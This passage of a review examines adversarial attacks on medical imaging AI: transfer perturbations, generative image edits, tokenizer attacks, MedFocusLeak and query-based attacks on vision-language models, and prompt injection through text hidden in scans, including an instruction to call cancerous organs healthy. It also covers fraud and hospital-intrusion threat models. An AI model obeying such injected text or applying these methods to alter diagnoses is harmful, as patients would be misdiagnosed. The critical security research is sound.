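| Different design, surrogate pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different design, surrogate not pre-trained | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| **Target not pre-trained, no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
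| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, different training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many different images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In the upper half of the table, the surrogate always had the same training images as the target. In the lower half, neither model was pre-trained.

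The attack on retinal photographs with a matching, pre-trained surrogate closely resembles Finlayson's black-box test, which used the same public photographs. The AUC was practically zero in both. When the surrogate had a different design and no pre-training, the same target's AUC was 0.86, so a result like Finlayson's mostly reflects how closely the attacker's model resembles the target.

Bortsova and colleagues suggested that pre-trained networks are similar because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. The results fit this fairly well. Pre-training improved accuracy most on retinal photographs, where it also made attacks transfer best. On lymph-node images, it did not improve accuracy and weakened transfer. Shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared between networks of different designs.

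A further test checked whether a small private set of training images would protect a manufacturer's product. The targets learned from 5% of the images and the surrogates from a separate 50%. The attacks barely affected targets without pre-training, but these had an AUC of only 0.61 on retinal photographs before any attack. Pre-trained targets had an AUC of 0.88 on retinal photographs, which fell to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same design and to 0.45 when it had a different one. On X-rays and lymph-node images, the same attacks lowered the AUC of pre-trained targets by at most 0.11.

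Even the harder tests probably made attacks easier than they would be against a commercial product, because both halves of the data came from the same collection, with the same kinds of equipment and labels. A commercial product may have been trained on images from other hospitals' scanners and may prepare its images differently. On the other hand, Bortsova and colleagues allowed no queries, and an attacker who can submit images to a product and see its answers could do better.

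They also disagreed with Ma and colleagues' view that medical models are easy to attack. In their black-box tests, perturbations became visible before they reached full strength. On X-rays, perturbations with a budget of 0.02 were visible, though subtle. The evidence on visibility is weak because the three lead researchers judged it themselves, comparing altered images with the originals side by side.

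### Pathology slides and vision transformers

The models discussed so far were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and combine information from neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared the two on microscope slides of tumours. They trained two research models, a convolutional network (ResNet) and a transformer, to distinguish three types of kidney cancer using slides from 897 patients, and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. On unaltered slides the models performed almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.958.

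White-box attacks harmed the ResNet more than the transformer. When perturbations were limited to 0.0015, the largest of three small limits, the ResNet's AUC fell to 0.429 and the transformer's to 0.827. The ResNet's AUC for telling two types of stomach cancer apart fell from 0.782 to zero at the same limit. An attack that uses only a model's outputs succeeded on 24% of image tiles against the ResNet and 3% against the transformer. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that large-scale use of AI in pathology should rely on transformers.

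That advice goes further than their tests support. When they raised the budget to 0.1, projected gradient descent succeeded on 64.0% of tiles against the ResNet and 60.9% against the transformer, so the transformer's advantage had nearly gone. They considered such attacks of little practical importance because 0.1 is "at the threshold for human perception". But in their blinded test, people began to notice the changes at 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for the ResNet. An attacker could apparently use a budget of 0.1, more than 60 times 0.0015, without being noticed, and they tested no budgets between the two.

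A budget of 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets an attacker change each pixel by less than 0.4 of a brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit file. If the attacker had to save the altered tile in that format, every pixel would round back to its original value and the attack would disappear. The transformer's clearest advantage is therefore against perturbations that could reach a model only through a more precise format or from inside the software.

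Transformers may have weaknesses of their own. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* argues that attackers can exploit the links a transformer makes between distant patches of an image, and cites attacks that do this. The paper concerns foundation models, which learn from as many as millions of slides and then supply the image features for many diagnostic tasks, so a weakness in one model could affect every task built on it.

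### Attacks that redraw the image

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used image generators to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. The paper calls these pictures adversarial images, but they change the anatomy shown, unlike the perturbations above, so the study addresses a different question. The researchers had mammograms from 1,284 women at one medical centre and trained the target, a research model, on those of about four-fifths of the women.

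The model had correctly classified 363 of the 438 original test images. After the images were altered, it reversed its answer on 251 of those 363 (69.1%). Removing cancer worked more often than adding it, as the model reversed its answer on 42 of the 44 cancer images and 209 of the 319 healthy ones. But once the cancer has been removed from an image, "no cancer" is the correct reading of it, as with a tumour painted out of a lung scan. The model's output matched the altered images' intended labels better (AUC 0.94) than it had matched the originals' real labels (AUC 0.82). This suggests that the generators produced the kind of evidence the model uses, but little can be concluded from it about whether pixel noise would have made the model misclassify images.

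Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to pick out the altered mammograms, and caught between 29% and 71% of them. In an earlier session where every image was real, some of the specialists recognised little more than half as real. After the specialists studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, two of them became significantly worse at recognising real ones. Zhou and colleagues did not ask for diagnoses, so it is unknown whether the specialists would have read the altered images the way the model did.

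A more recent method combines a generator with the gradient calculations used for perturbations. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes images by removing noise under the guidance of a text prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. Compress a real X-ray into a smaller set of numbers and add noise to them.
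2. Have the generator remove the noise, guided by a short prompt that contains an invented word.
3. Turn the result back into an X-ray and give it to the classifier.
4. Use the classifier's gradient to change how the software represents the prompt, so that the next X-ray comes closer to producing a wrong answer, and repeat.

This is a white-box attack because step 4 needs the classifier's weights. The method favours results close to the original image but sets no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. Pal and colleagues attacked research classifiers of three designs. In a test for one condition, a partly collapsed lung, the classifiers' AUCs fell from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. In a test covering 15 labels, they fell from about 0.8 to 0.44–0.49. The researchers did not test whether images made for one classifier would fool another.

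Pal and colleagues reported that their method did more damage than the standard attacks, but the standard attacks performed strangely. Projected gradient descent lowered the ResNet's AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745 in the single-condition test, although white-box attacks of this kind had reduced a ResNet-50's AUC to zero in 2018. Bortsova and colleagues list as a basic check for such studies that an iterated white-box attack should do better than a one-step attack. It did worse in three of Pal and colleagues' six comparisons. Their new method may still be the strongest, but comparing it with badly tuned attacks can't show that.

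In the single-condition test, a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered X-rays, so most of these images made the classifier err without changing the diagnosis a person would make. In the test with many diseases, the reading stayed the same for only 73.8%. For about a quarter of those images, the method seems to have changed what the X-ray showed, much as Zhou and colleagues' generators did. This is a first estimate, and Pal and colleagues wanted more radiologists to repeat the assessment.

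### Attacks on medical image tokenizers

Some newer systems convert an image into a sequence of codes before classifying it. A component called a tokenizer computes a list of numbers for each small area of the image, then replaces each list with the nearest code in a fixed codebook. A later model can rebuild a picture from the codes and classify that, or classify the codes directly.

In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked four public tokenizers, which convert images into codes and rebuild images from those codes. They used chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images, with up to 256 of each kind. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about one brightness level. In one attack, the attacker knew the correct diagnosis and had the weights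 of both the tokenizer and the classifier. AUC on the rebuilt images fell from at least 0.85 to 0.013 or less for all four tokenizers, but the same perturbations left AUC at 0.74 or more when a classifier read the codes directly. The classifiers' AUC also fell to zero when the researchers attacked them without a tokenizer, so the tokenizers are not the main cause of the failure on rebuilt images.

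The second attack needed only the tokenizer's published weights, not the diagnosis or access to the classifier. It pushed the numbers for each area of an image past the boundary where that area's code changes. Classification from rebuilt images still worked, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.92. Classification directly from the codes became unreliable for MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, whose AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.239. The AUC for UniTok, which has the same design but was trained on general images, fell only from 0.907 to 0.721. Training on medical images had given MedITok the best accuracy on unaltered images but no protection against the attack. Loughzali and colleagues acknowledge that other differences in training may have contributed to the gap between the tokenizers.

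A control attack that stopped pushing as soon as a code changed altered 99% of MedITok's codes, as the full attack did, but AUC stayed at 0.868. The damage depended on how far the attack moved the underlying numbers, so a count of changed codes would be a poor measure of risk.

The researchers also tried the second attack on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and used MedITok to read them. With a budget four times as large and 20 images from each collection, only 1% of its answers remained correct, compared with 98% under the control attack. LLaVA-Med is a public research model. The researchers call it "deployed" but do not show that any clinic uses it. In their tests, random noise of the same size as the attack changed 75% of the codes but did not harm the answers. This counts against their suggestion that scanning or compression could cause the same failures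 without an attacker.

### What a success rate says about errors in a clinic

A high attack success rate in these tests shows that a model that is accurate on unaltered images can still misclassify images that someone has altered to cause errors. It also gives manufacturers a reason to test their products, particularly those built on the same public networks. It does not measure how often a clinic's AI will be wrong, because that depends on how many of the clinic's images someone has altered.

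If a is the share of images that have been altered, e₀ the error rate on ordinary images and e₁ the error rate on altered ones, the overall error rate is (1 − a) × e₀ + a × e₁. For Finlayson's retinal model under white-box attack, e₀ was 9% and e₁ was 100%. If one photograph in 1,000 were altered, the model would make about 9,091 errors in 100,000 photographs instead of 9,000. The studies above do not estimate a. The overall error rate also would not reflect the harm to the affected patients, since an attacker would choose the images where a wrong answer mattered most.

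The reported success rate also depends on which images the researchers count. Zhou and colleagues' 69.1% is a share of the images the model had first classified correctly, and it would be 57% of all 438 test images. Cancers made up 17% of that test set, far more than in routine screening, and the attack worked better on them, so it would succeed somewhat less often on a screening clinic's images. Pal and colleagues describe keeping the altered X-rays that fooled the classifier for later evaluation, so their clinician's figures may not cover failed attempts. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues counted successes on single tiles, but a pathologist needs one diagnosis per patient, based on many tiles.

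Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the altered image goes directly into the network. In a hospital, software may first crop, resize or compress the image, which could weaken a perturbation that the attacker had not designed to survive those steps.

A wrong output from the AI does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision about a patient. Zhou and colleagues argue that radiologists might easily catch pixel noise attacks, because the AI's answer would not match what they see in the image. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker could pick borderline cases, where even specialists disagree and a wrong answer looks reasonable. Resolving this would require showing clinicians altered images with the AI's wrong answers and recording their decisions, which none of the seven studies did.

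## Attacks on AI that describes scans in words

Because a vision-language model answers in sentences, one altered scan can produce a wrong finding with a location and a likely cause. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that described a possible tumour in a brain MRI. After the researchers altered the scan, the model reported a normal brain with no masses or lesions. Both answers read like ordinary clinical notes, and neither came with a confidence score that a hospital could use to identify doubtful cases.

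Patients who have a digital copy of their scan can also upload it to a general assistant and get an answer that no clinician reads. This makes attacks easier, because an altered X-ray in a hospital has to look normal to a radiologist, but most patients could not tell added noise from the grain of an ordinary scan.

Whether an assistant will answer depends on the model and the type of image. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 refused radiology images, so Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) had to leave it out of the analysis in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. Gemini 1.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, later accepted every surgical video that Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) submitted for *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. Ghosh and colleagues also obtained written findings on X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans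 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.

### MedFocusLeak

Ghosh and colleagues' attack, MedFocusLeak, leaves the diagnostically important part of a scan alone and changes only the background. It relies on transfer from public models and works as follows:

1. An OpenAI model makes a few small edits to the original findings, such as changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The edited text is the wrong diagnosis that the attacker wants.
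2. Software writes this text on a blank white image, then alternately adjusts the pixels and swaps words to strengthen the effect on public models. The result serves as the target image.
3. MedSAM, a public tool that outlines structures in medical images, marks the region that matters for diagnosis. The attack may change only the ten largest square patches outside it.
4. Over 300 steps, the attack changes those patches so that the scan's embedding moves towards the target's in four public CLIP encoders. The budget is 16/255, twice the one Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used for most of their attacks on general assistants.
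5. An extra term in the loss draws the model's attention to the background.

Attention here means the weights inside a model that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer. If the diagnostic region gets total weight A₁ and the background gets A₂, the extra term is log(A₁) − log(A₂). The term is 1.39 when the diagnostic region gets 80% of the attention and zero when the two weights are equal. Reducing it therefore shifts attention to the background.

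The researchers used 1,000 public images of six types: X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammography and close-up photographs of skin. An AI judge compared each model's findings before and after the attack and scored the change from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores, alongside those for the best of five earlier attacks on each model.

| Target | Best earlier attack | MedFocusLeak |
|---|---|---|
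| InternVL-8B (general, public) | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| QwenVL-7B (general, public) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical, public) | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 (general, closed) | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general, closed) | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical, public) | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The average score of 0.48 reflects how much the model's answers changed and does not mean that 48% of diagnoses were wrong. The judge's instructions reserve 0.2 to 0.3 for answers in which no meaningful diagnostic detail changed, so an attack that does nothing should score about 0.25. Scores of 0.4 to 0.6 mean a partial or ambiguous change, and clear successes start at 0.7. An average of 0.48 could come from many ambiguous changes or from a mix of clear successes and failures. The judge compared the new answer with the model's earlier answer, not with the patient's true diagnosis, so a change from a wrong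 finding to a right one could count as a success.

Very low scores are also misleading. The judge gave scores near zero to answers that named the wrong type of scan or brought in unrelated findings. An earlier method, FOA-Attack, scored 0.07 on GPT-5, possibly because it changed the answers so much that they were no longer plausible. In the ultrasound results, the columns for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision are labelled "predicted" without explanation, so those figures may not be measurements.

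The human test by Ghosh and colleagues does not support their description of the changes as imperceptible. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, compared altered images with the originals and rated their quality at 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 5 means indistinguishable from the original and 3 means noticeably changed but still interpretable. A clinician who had never seen the original might notice less. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, which should make the changes harder to see, the attack's score fell to 0.34 on Gemini and 0.29 on MedVLM-R1, close to what an attack with no effect would get.

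### Whether the attacker must change the question too

MedFocusLeak's threat model lets the attacker change "the image and/or prompt". Many people could alter an image file without controlling what a doctor or patient types. A clinic that sends a scan on a disc, for example, controls only the file. Changing the prompt requires access to something between the user and the model, such as hospital software that adds standard instructions to each request. Clusmann and colleagues point out that a malicious browser extension would be enough.

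The paper is unclear about whether its tests used this power. Its evaluation protocol says that each model received the same prompt before and after the attack. One test used "only text", but its images were still altered. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.81, where 1 means no change. This suggests that "text" mostly means the wording used to build the target image. If so, an attacker who controlled only the image could achieve the scores in the table.

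If the tests did change the user's prompt, the "only image" test is the better guide. Its scores were 0.47 for QwenVL, 0.28 for MedVLM-R1 and 0.26 for Gemini. The attack on Gemini would then have failed by the judge's own scale. An attacker who can rewrite the prompt also has little need to alter pixels. Clusmann and colleagues typed an instruction to name the organ and say it looked healthy, which produced harmful answers in nearly all cases for three of the four models they tested.

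### Attacks that use the model's answers

The attack in *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) queries its target while computing the change to the image, which MedFocusLeak doesn't need to do. The targets were two sizes of MedGemma, Google's public medical model, and a small version of Qwen3-VL, a general model. The questions came from MedXpertQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice medical questions, and the images included radiology scans, pathology images and heart traces. The attack changed more than 40% of the answers that were originally correct.

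The attacker needs next-token scores, which show how likely the model considers each possible next word or letter. In a multiple-choice test, they show how close the model is to switching from, say, B to C. Without the model's weights, the attacker can estimate the gradient by testing small changes. For a pattern of changes u and a small step h, the slope of the loss is roughly

[L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u)] / 2h

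which takes two queries. Testing every number in a 224 by 224 colour image separately would take about 300,000 queries for a single step. The attack therefore favours low-frequency patterns, which vary smoothly across the image. If an attacker described the change with a coarse 16 by 16 grid in three colours, for example, there would be only 768 numbers to adjust instead of 150,528.

An ordinary chat window shows only the finished answer, so it gives this attacker no useful information until the answer changes. Developer interfaces can return next-token scores if the provider allows it. Software that hospitals might use to run a public model themselves can usually return these scores too, and its administrator decides who sees them. But if a hospital runs an unmodified copy of MedGemma, an attacker can download the same model and compute exact gradients without querying the hospital's copy.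 The query attack is most useful when the scores are available but the weights are private, as with a company's own modified version of a public model.

The 40% figure also covers only multiple-choice answers. Some correct answers to hard questions are lucky guesses, which may be easy to change. A written report has no single answer letter for the attacker to track, and changing one word may leave the diagnosis the same. The attack was weaker when it could change only brightness, not colour. That should make attacks on X-rays, CT and MRI harder, provided the software converts every incoming file to greyscale.

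The attacker also may not know what the user will ask. Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *SPARTA*, tried to compute perturbations that work whatever the question. Their method changes the image's frequency components and trains the perturbation against a stand-in question whose wording also changes during training. Across three medical models and four sets of questions, it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the baseline.

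An attacker using the older method would therefore have achieved more than 90% of SPARTA's success rate. MedFocusLeak also beat the best earlier attack only modestly, by 0.05 to 0.10 on every model, while its own score ranged from 0.40 to 0.79 depending on the target. Once an attack is reasonably good, the choice of target seems to matter more than further improvements in method.

Some studies use the language of adversarial perturbations for much cruder changes. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) describes its image changes as imperceptible, but they include random noise, checkerboard patches and up to 20 arrows drawn on a scan. None of these is optimised pixel by pixel against a model, so the results provide little evidence about the attacks above.

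### Words placed in the scan

An attacker can instead embed text in the image. Security researchers call this prompt injection when the text acts as an instruction that conflicts with the user's.

Clusmann and colleagues tested this attack on images from 18 cancer cases, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. The hidden instruction told the model to describe the organ but say it looked healthy. The researchers typed the instruction into the prompt, wrote it beside the scan or put it in an earlier image in the same conversation. They also varied the contrast and size of the text in the images. A physician checked whether each answer reported the cancer. The table shows the share of answers that missed it, averaged over all versions of the attack.

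| Model | Missed without attack | Missed with attack | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate is the percentage-point increase in the share of cancers missed, so it leaves out mistakes the models made without the attack. Low-contrast text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Having a second copy of the model check for malicious content did not solve the problem for three of the four models. The models all date from 2024, and 18 cases are too few to compare types of scan with any confidence.

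Every image in that study showed cancer, so it could measure only missed cancers. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) also tested false alarms in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*. They asked ten models, none validated for clinical diagnosis, whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. Without an attack, the median model was right 69% of the time and wrongly reported a tumour in 41% of the healthy scans.

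When the researchers inserted a visible radiology report into the images, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy scan. A doctor might also believe a report attached to a scan, which makes this result less surprising. More worryingly, text that human reviewers could not see raised the median false-positive rate from 41% without an attack to 84% and reduced accuracy to 43%, with a median attack success rate of 57%. Instructions designed to make the models resist such text lowered the false-positive rate only to 67%, and three models still reported a tumour in every healthy scan.

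Newer models are also vulnerable to false text in video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues gave four models 100 surgical clips and asked about findings such as bleeding, polyps and sponges left in the patient. False text shown throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four, from 80% to 50%, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. Text shown only early or late in a clip reduced accuracy less.

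They then looked more closely at ten clips that showed bleeding. A false statement disguised as device information reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 80% to 50%, as much as an obvious overlay did. Gemini 2.5 Pro still recognised bleeding 93% of the time with the disguised statement, compared with 77% with the obvious overlay. When the researchers asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering, the false text made these assessments less accurate too. They concluded that the text disrupts how models perceive the video, but the written assessments might instead justify an answer the model had already taken from the text. Either way, a surgeon could read the assessments as support for the wrong conclusion.

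### Why a second check may agree with the error

Some medical systems combine a vision-language model with other tools, partly so that one can expose the other's mistakes. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 344 photographs of skin. One part retrieved similar photographs with known diagnoses and took a majority vote of those diagnoses. A vision-language model then received this evidence and gave its own answer. The researchers added low-contrast text over the lesion in the photographs that contradicted the true diagnosis, such as "benign lesion, no malignancy" on a cancer.

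When the system cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching for similar cases, both parts gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 35% when it searched with the whole photograph. In one example photograph, shrinking the whole image to the size the search tool needed left the letters 2.6 pixels high, too small for the tool to read reliably. Cropping first left them 9.1 pixels high.

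Searching with the whole photograph instead of a cropped one made errors easier to detect but did not make the system more accurate overall. The paper's percentages imply that at least one of the system's two parts was wrong in about 77% of cases with cropping and 81% without it. These totals include mistakes the models would have made without any added text. The two parts disagreed more often without cropping, so comparing their answers caught 57% of the faulty cases instead of 29%. A hospital could therefore make attacks harder to detect just by changing the order in which its software crops and searches.

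### Comparing the two routes

Researchers have mostly tested computed perturbations and embedded text on different scans, with different measures of success. The figures below therefore show what each type of attack can do, but not which is more effective.

| | Computed perturbation | Embedded text |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Hundreds of optimisation steps per image, or many queries | A sentence and an image editor |
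| What the attacker needs | Similar public models, or the target's next-token scores | A system that reads text, and wording that affects it |
| Visibility | Faint noise; Ghosh and colleagues' raters gave image quality 3.5 out of 5 | Obvious, very small, or too faint for reviewers to see |
| Result on closed or commercial models | Average change score of 0.48 on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of cancers missed up by 33 to 67 percentage points in Clusmann and colleagues' four models; median success of 57% with hidden text in Akbasli and colleagues' ten |
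| What may weaken it | Added noise, or cropping out the altered background | Shrinking the image, or removing text from it |

MedFocusLeak takes much more effort than adding low-contrast text to an image, but does little more to hide the attack. In Clusmann and colleagues' low-contrast images, the letters had a brightness of 23 on the 255-level scale against a background of 6, a difference of 17 levels. MedFocusLeak can change a pixel by up to 16 levels. The letters also sat in a blank area beside the scan, so they did not disturb the anatomy any more than MedFocusLeak did.

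Computed perturbations hide an attacker's aim better than hidden text does. Anyone who finds hidden text can read what the attacker wanted, but perturbations don't reveal this, and an investigator might mistake them for a poor-quality scan. Defences can also weaken them, however. When Ghosh and colleagues passed their images through defences such as added noise, the attack's score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on QwenVL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, which is close to no effect.

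Text in an image can also mislead a model when no attacker put it there. In 2025, EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre at TU Dresden, announced a study in *NEJM AI* which found that such "incidental" prompt injections in microscope images could impair AI models' judgement. Removing all text from scans before a model processes them would often remove information the model needs, such as the marker that distinguishes left from right.

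## Whether anyone could and would attack diagnosis this way

In laboratory tests, researchers give the altered image directly to the model. An attacker outside the laboratory needs a way to get the image to the model, and a reason to prefer this method to simpler kinds of fraud and sabotage. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that health care offers both.

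Their article appeared in *Science*, and three of its six authors had worked on the 2018 experiments with retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images. They acknowledged that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care, so they argued from motive and opportunity. Their four premises are that payments depend on diagnoses, automated checks will decide more claims, some people who stand to gain also control the images, and medical software changes slowly.

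### The argument and the objections to it

US insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes that record each diagnosis and procedure. In the 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion a year and said that "upcoding", or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, was rampant. Bortsova and colleagues cite a worldwide figure of $455 billion, though it includes honest errors as well as fraud. Drug companies also have a motive, because a trial's scans can decide whether a drug is approved. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that one study put the median revenue of a cancer drug as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval.

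These sums show a motive for fraud, but not for this kind of fraud. None of the schemes they describe needed an altered image, and changing a billing code takes much less skill than computing a perturbation. They answer that people already tailor submissions to the software that judges them. They cite the Endocrine Society's website, which advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the conditions that make up metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, because insurers would probably refuse a claim for the syndrome itself. This advice wasn't fraudulent, but people could start tailoring images in the same way once insurers' software judges those too.

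The weakest part of the argument is the prediction that insurers will make payment depend on an algorithm. The 2018 paper called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before they paid. The 2019 article reported that many insurers were beginning to ask for images as proof, and gave a hypothetical example of one running a photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying for its removal. It named no insurer that did so. Hospitals have adopted AI since then, but that does not mean that insurers' payments depend on it. *RunSafe Security Releases 2026 Medical Device Cybersecurity Index* (Cox, 2026) reports that in a security company's survey of 551 healthcare professionals, 57% said they used AI-enabled or AI-assisted technology.

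A human reviewer might also catch the error, as Zhou and colleagues argued. Finlayson and colleagues replied that a dishonest doctor could choose borderline cases. That is a good reply, but this strategy would limit the fraud to those cases.

The third premise, that some parties control the images they submit, is the most secure. A dermatologist who takes a photograph, stores it and sends it to the insurer can alter it without breaking into any system. The dermatologist could also send a photograph of another patient's melanoma, and Finlayson and colleagues think fraudsters would probably start there. But retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search its files for images submitted twice. A perturbed image of the right patient would pass both checks because the perturbation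 leaves the identifying details intact.

This explains why a fraudster might stop swapping images, but not why they would choose a perturbation next. They could instead use an image generator to add a small lesion that a human reviewer could see to the patient's own photograph, which would also preserve most identifying details. Newer generators have made such edits easier, so the reply is weaker than it was.

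Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected to the word "attack". Doctors often adjust what they enter into a computer system to correct its mistakes, which Slee calls a workaround. If the true diagnosis is unknown, nobody can tell whether a doctor who changed the input fooled the software or corrected it. The *Science* article describes a doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid and types phrases that she knows the insurer's software will accept. It also notes that a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle, and that rotating an image can be enough to change a classifier's answer.

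Slee also complained that the article neglects attacks by insurers, but the 2018 paper includes an example. An insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic eye disease, so it adds noise to mildly positive photographs to reduce the number of operations.

As evidence that medical software changes slowly, Finlayson and colleagues noted that in 2013 most US hospitals still used a version of the disease codes from 1978, although its replacement dated from 1990. Switching could cost a major health centre up to $20 million. Old software is still common. In the survey that Cox reports, 44% of respondents used devices with known, unpatched vulnerabilities and 28% used devices that their makers no longer supported.

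However, the vulnerable classifier in the mole example belongs to the insurer, and the article describes insurers as heavy investors in machine learning. They might replace a classifier much faster than a hospital replaces its archive. Slow hospital software could also delay the automated checks that the argument depends on. Finlayson and colleagues would probably answer that quick updates help only if there is something better to install. In 2019, they considered it an open problem to build a model that was both highly accurate and resistant to these attacks.

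They asked whether to act early, at the risk of planning for the wrong threats, or to wait until people had settled how to use medical AI. They did not conclude that hospitals should stop using it. Slee thought waiting would make AI look cheaper than it was, because hospitals would buy it before anyone had worked out the cost of policing it.

### From the scanner to the reader

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) described how a scan usually moves through a hospital, based on published descriptions, commercial systems and their own surveys. A technician controls the scanner from a workstation, usually a Windows PC. The workstation saves the scan as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, and sends them over the hospital's network to the PACS, the archive that stores and distributes them. A separate radiology information system tracks orders and reports. A radiologist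 opens the scan on a workstation, a home computer or sometimes a phone, and writes a report for the doctor who ordered the scan. If the hospital uses an AI tool, the tool needs its own copy of the scan, which can come from the scanner's workstation or the archive.

| Point on the route | Who could alter the image there | Who would receive the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Before capture, for example with a sticker on the lens | The person taking the picture | Everyone, and no clean original exists |
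| Scanner workstation | A technician, or an intruder who installs malware | Everyone |
| Cable between scanner and archive | Someone who connects a device to it, if the traffic is unencrypted | Everyone |
| PACS archive | An administrator, or an intruder with a stolen password | Anyone who opens the scan afterwards |
| Input to the AI tool | Whoever runs the tool, or an intruder | Only the AI |
| Radiologist's computer | An intruder who infects the viewing software | Only that reader |
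| Copy on a disc or sent to another organisation | A patient, clinic or trial site | The second hospital, insurer or regulator |

A perturbation works only if it is in the image that the AI analyses. If the AI has already analysed the scan, perturbing the archived copy achieves nothing unless someone runs the software again. Malware on the radiologist's computer could add a fake tumour for the radiologist to see, but it would be of little use for a perturbation if the AI runs elsewhere.

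The perturbation also has to survive any processing before the AI reads the image. Bortsova and colleagues' X-ray classifiers, for example, worked on images reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, so a pattern added to a full-size file would have to work after the reduction. An attacker who knows how the software resizes images can make such a pattern by including that step in the calculation. Compression may matter less, since Mirsky and colleagues note that hospitals usually leave scans uncompressed.

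### Intruders and submitters

Most of the points in the table are useful only to an insider or to someone who has broken into the hospital's systems. An intruder has to find the right patient's scan and change it before the radiologist opens it, which may be minutes after the scan. Mirsky and colleagues expected intruders to rely on malware that works by itself, because many archives have no direct connection to the internet. They listed several ways in, including a misleading email to the department's administrative assistant, a weakly protected partner clinic, the hospital's Wi-Fi and a visit from someone posing as a repair technician.

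A submitter already holds the image and has a legitimate reason to send it to someone else. The submitter could be a clinic billing an insurer, a person claiming for an injury or a company running a drug trial. Submitters have time to work on the image and can discard versions that fail on their own surrogate model. But their names are on the submission, and fraud usually pays only if they repeat it.

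Mirsky and colleagues described a claimant who buys disability insurance, stages a car accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan. They thought a small clinic would be a much easier target for insurance fraud than a hospital. Insiders can reach other people's scans without breaking in, and Mirsky and colleagues cited a 2018 report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on health care to internal threats.

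Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to ask whether users have a motive to manipulate the system's output, and whether they could change its input unnoticed. A clinic meets both conditions if it is paid for each procedure that an insurer's software approves. A radiologist who uses AI as a second opinion would usually have no reason to deceive it.

There is plenty of evidence that intruders could reach medical images. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues reported that a quick search had found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. In 2020, the security company CybelAngel found more than 45 million image files on over 2,140 unprotected servers in 67 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Millions of Medical Imaging Files Freely Accessible on Unprotected Servers*. Some login pages accepted a blank username and password. TecnoAndroid's *Sanità sotto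 attacco* (2026) reports almost 393,000 exposed healthcare devices and platforms worldwide in July 2026. It does not give a source for this count, which also includes hospital management systems, so it does not show that the number of exposed image servers has grown.

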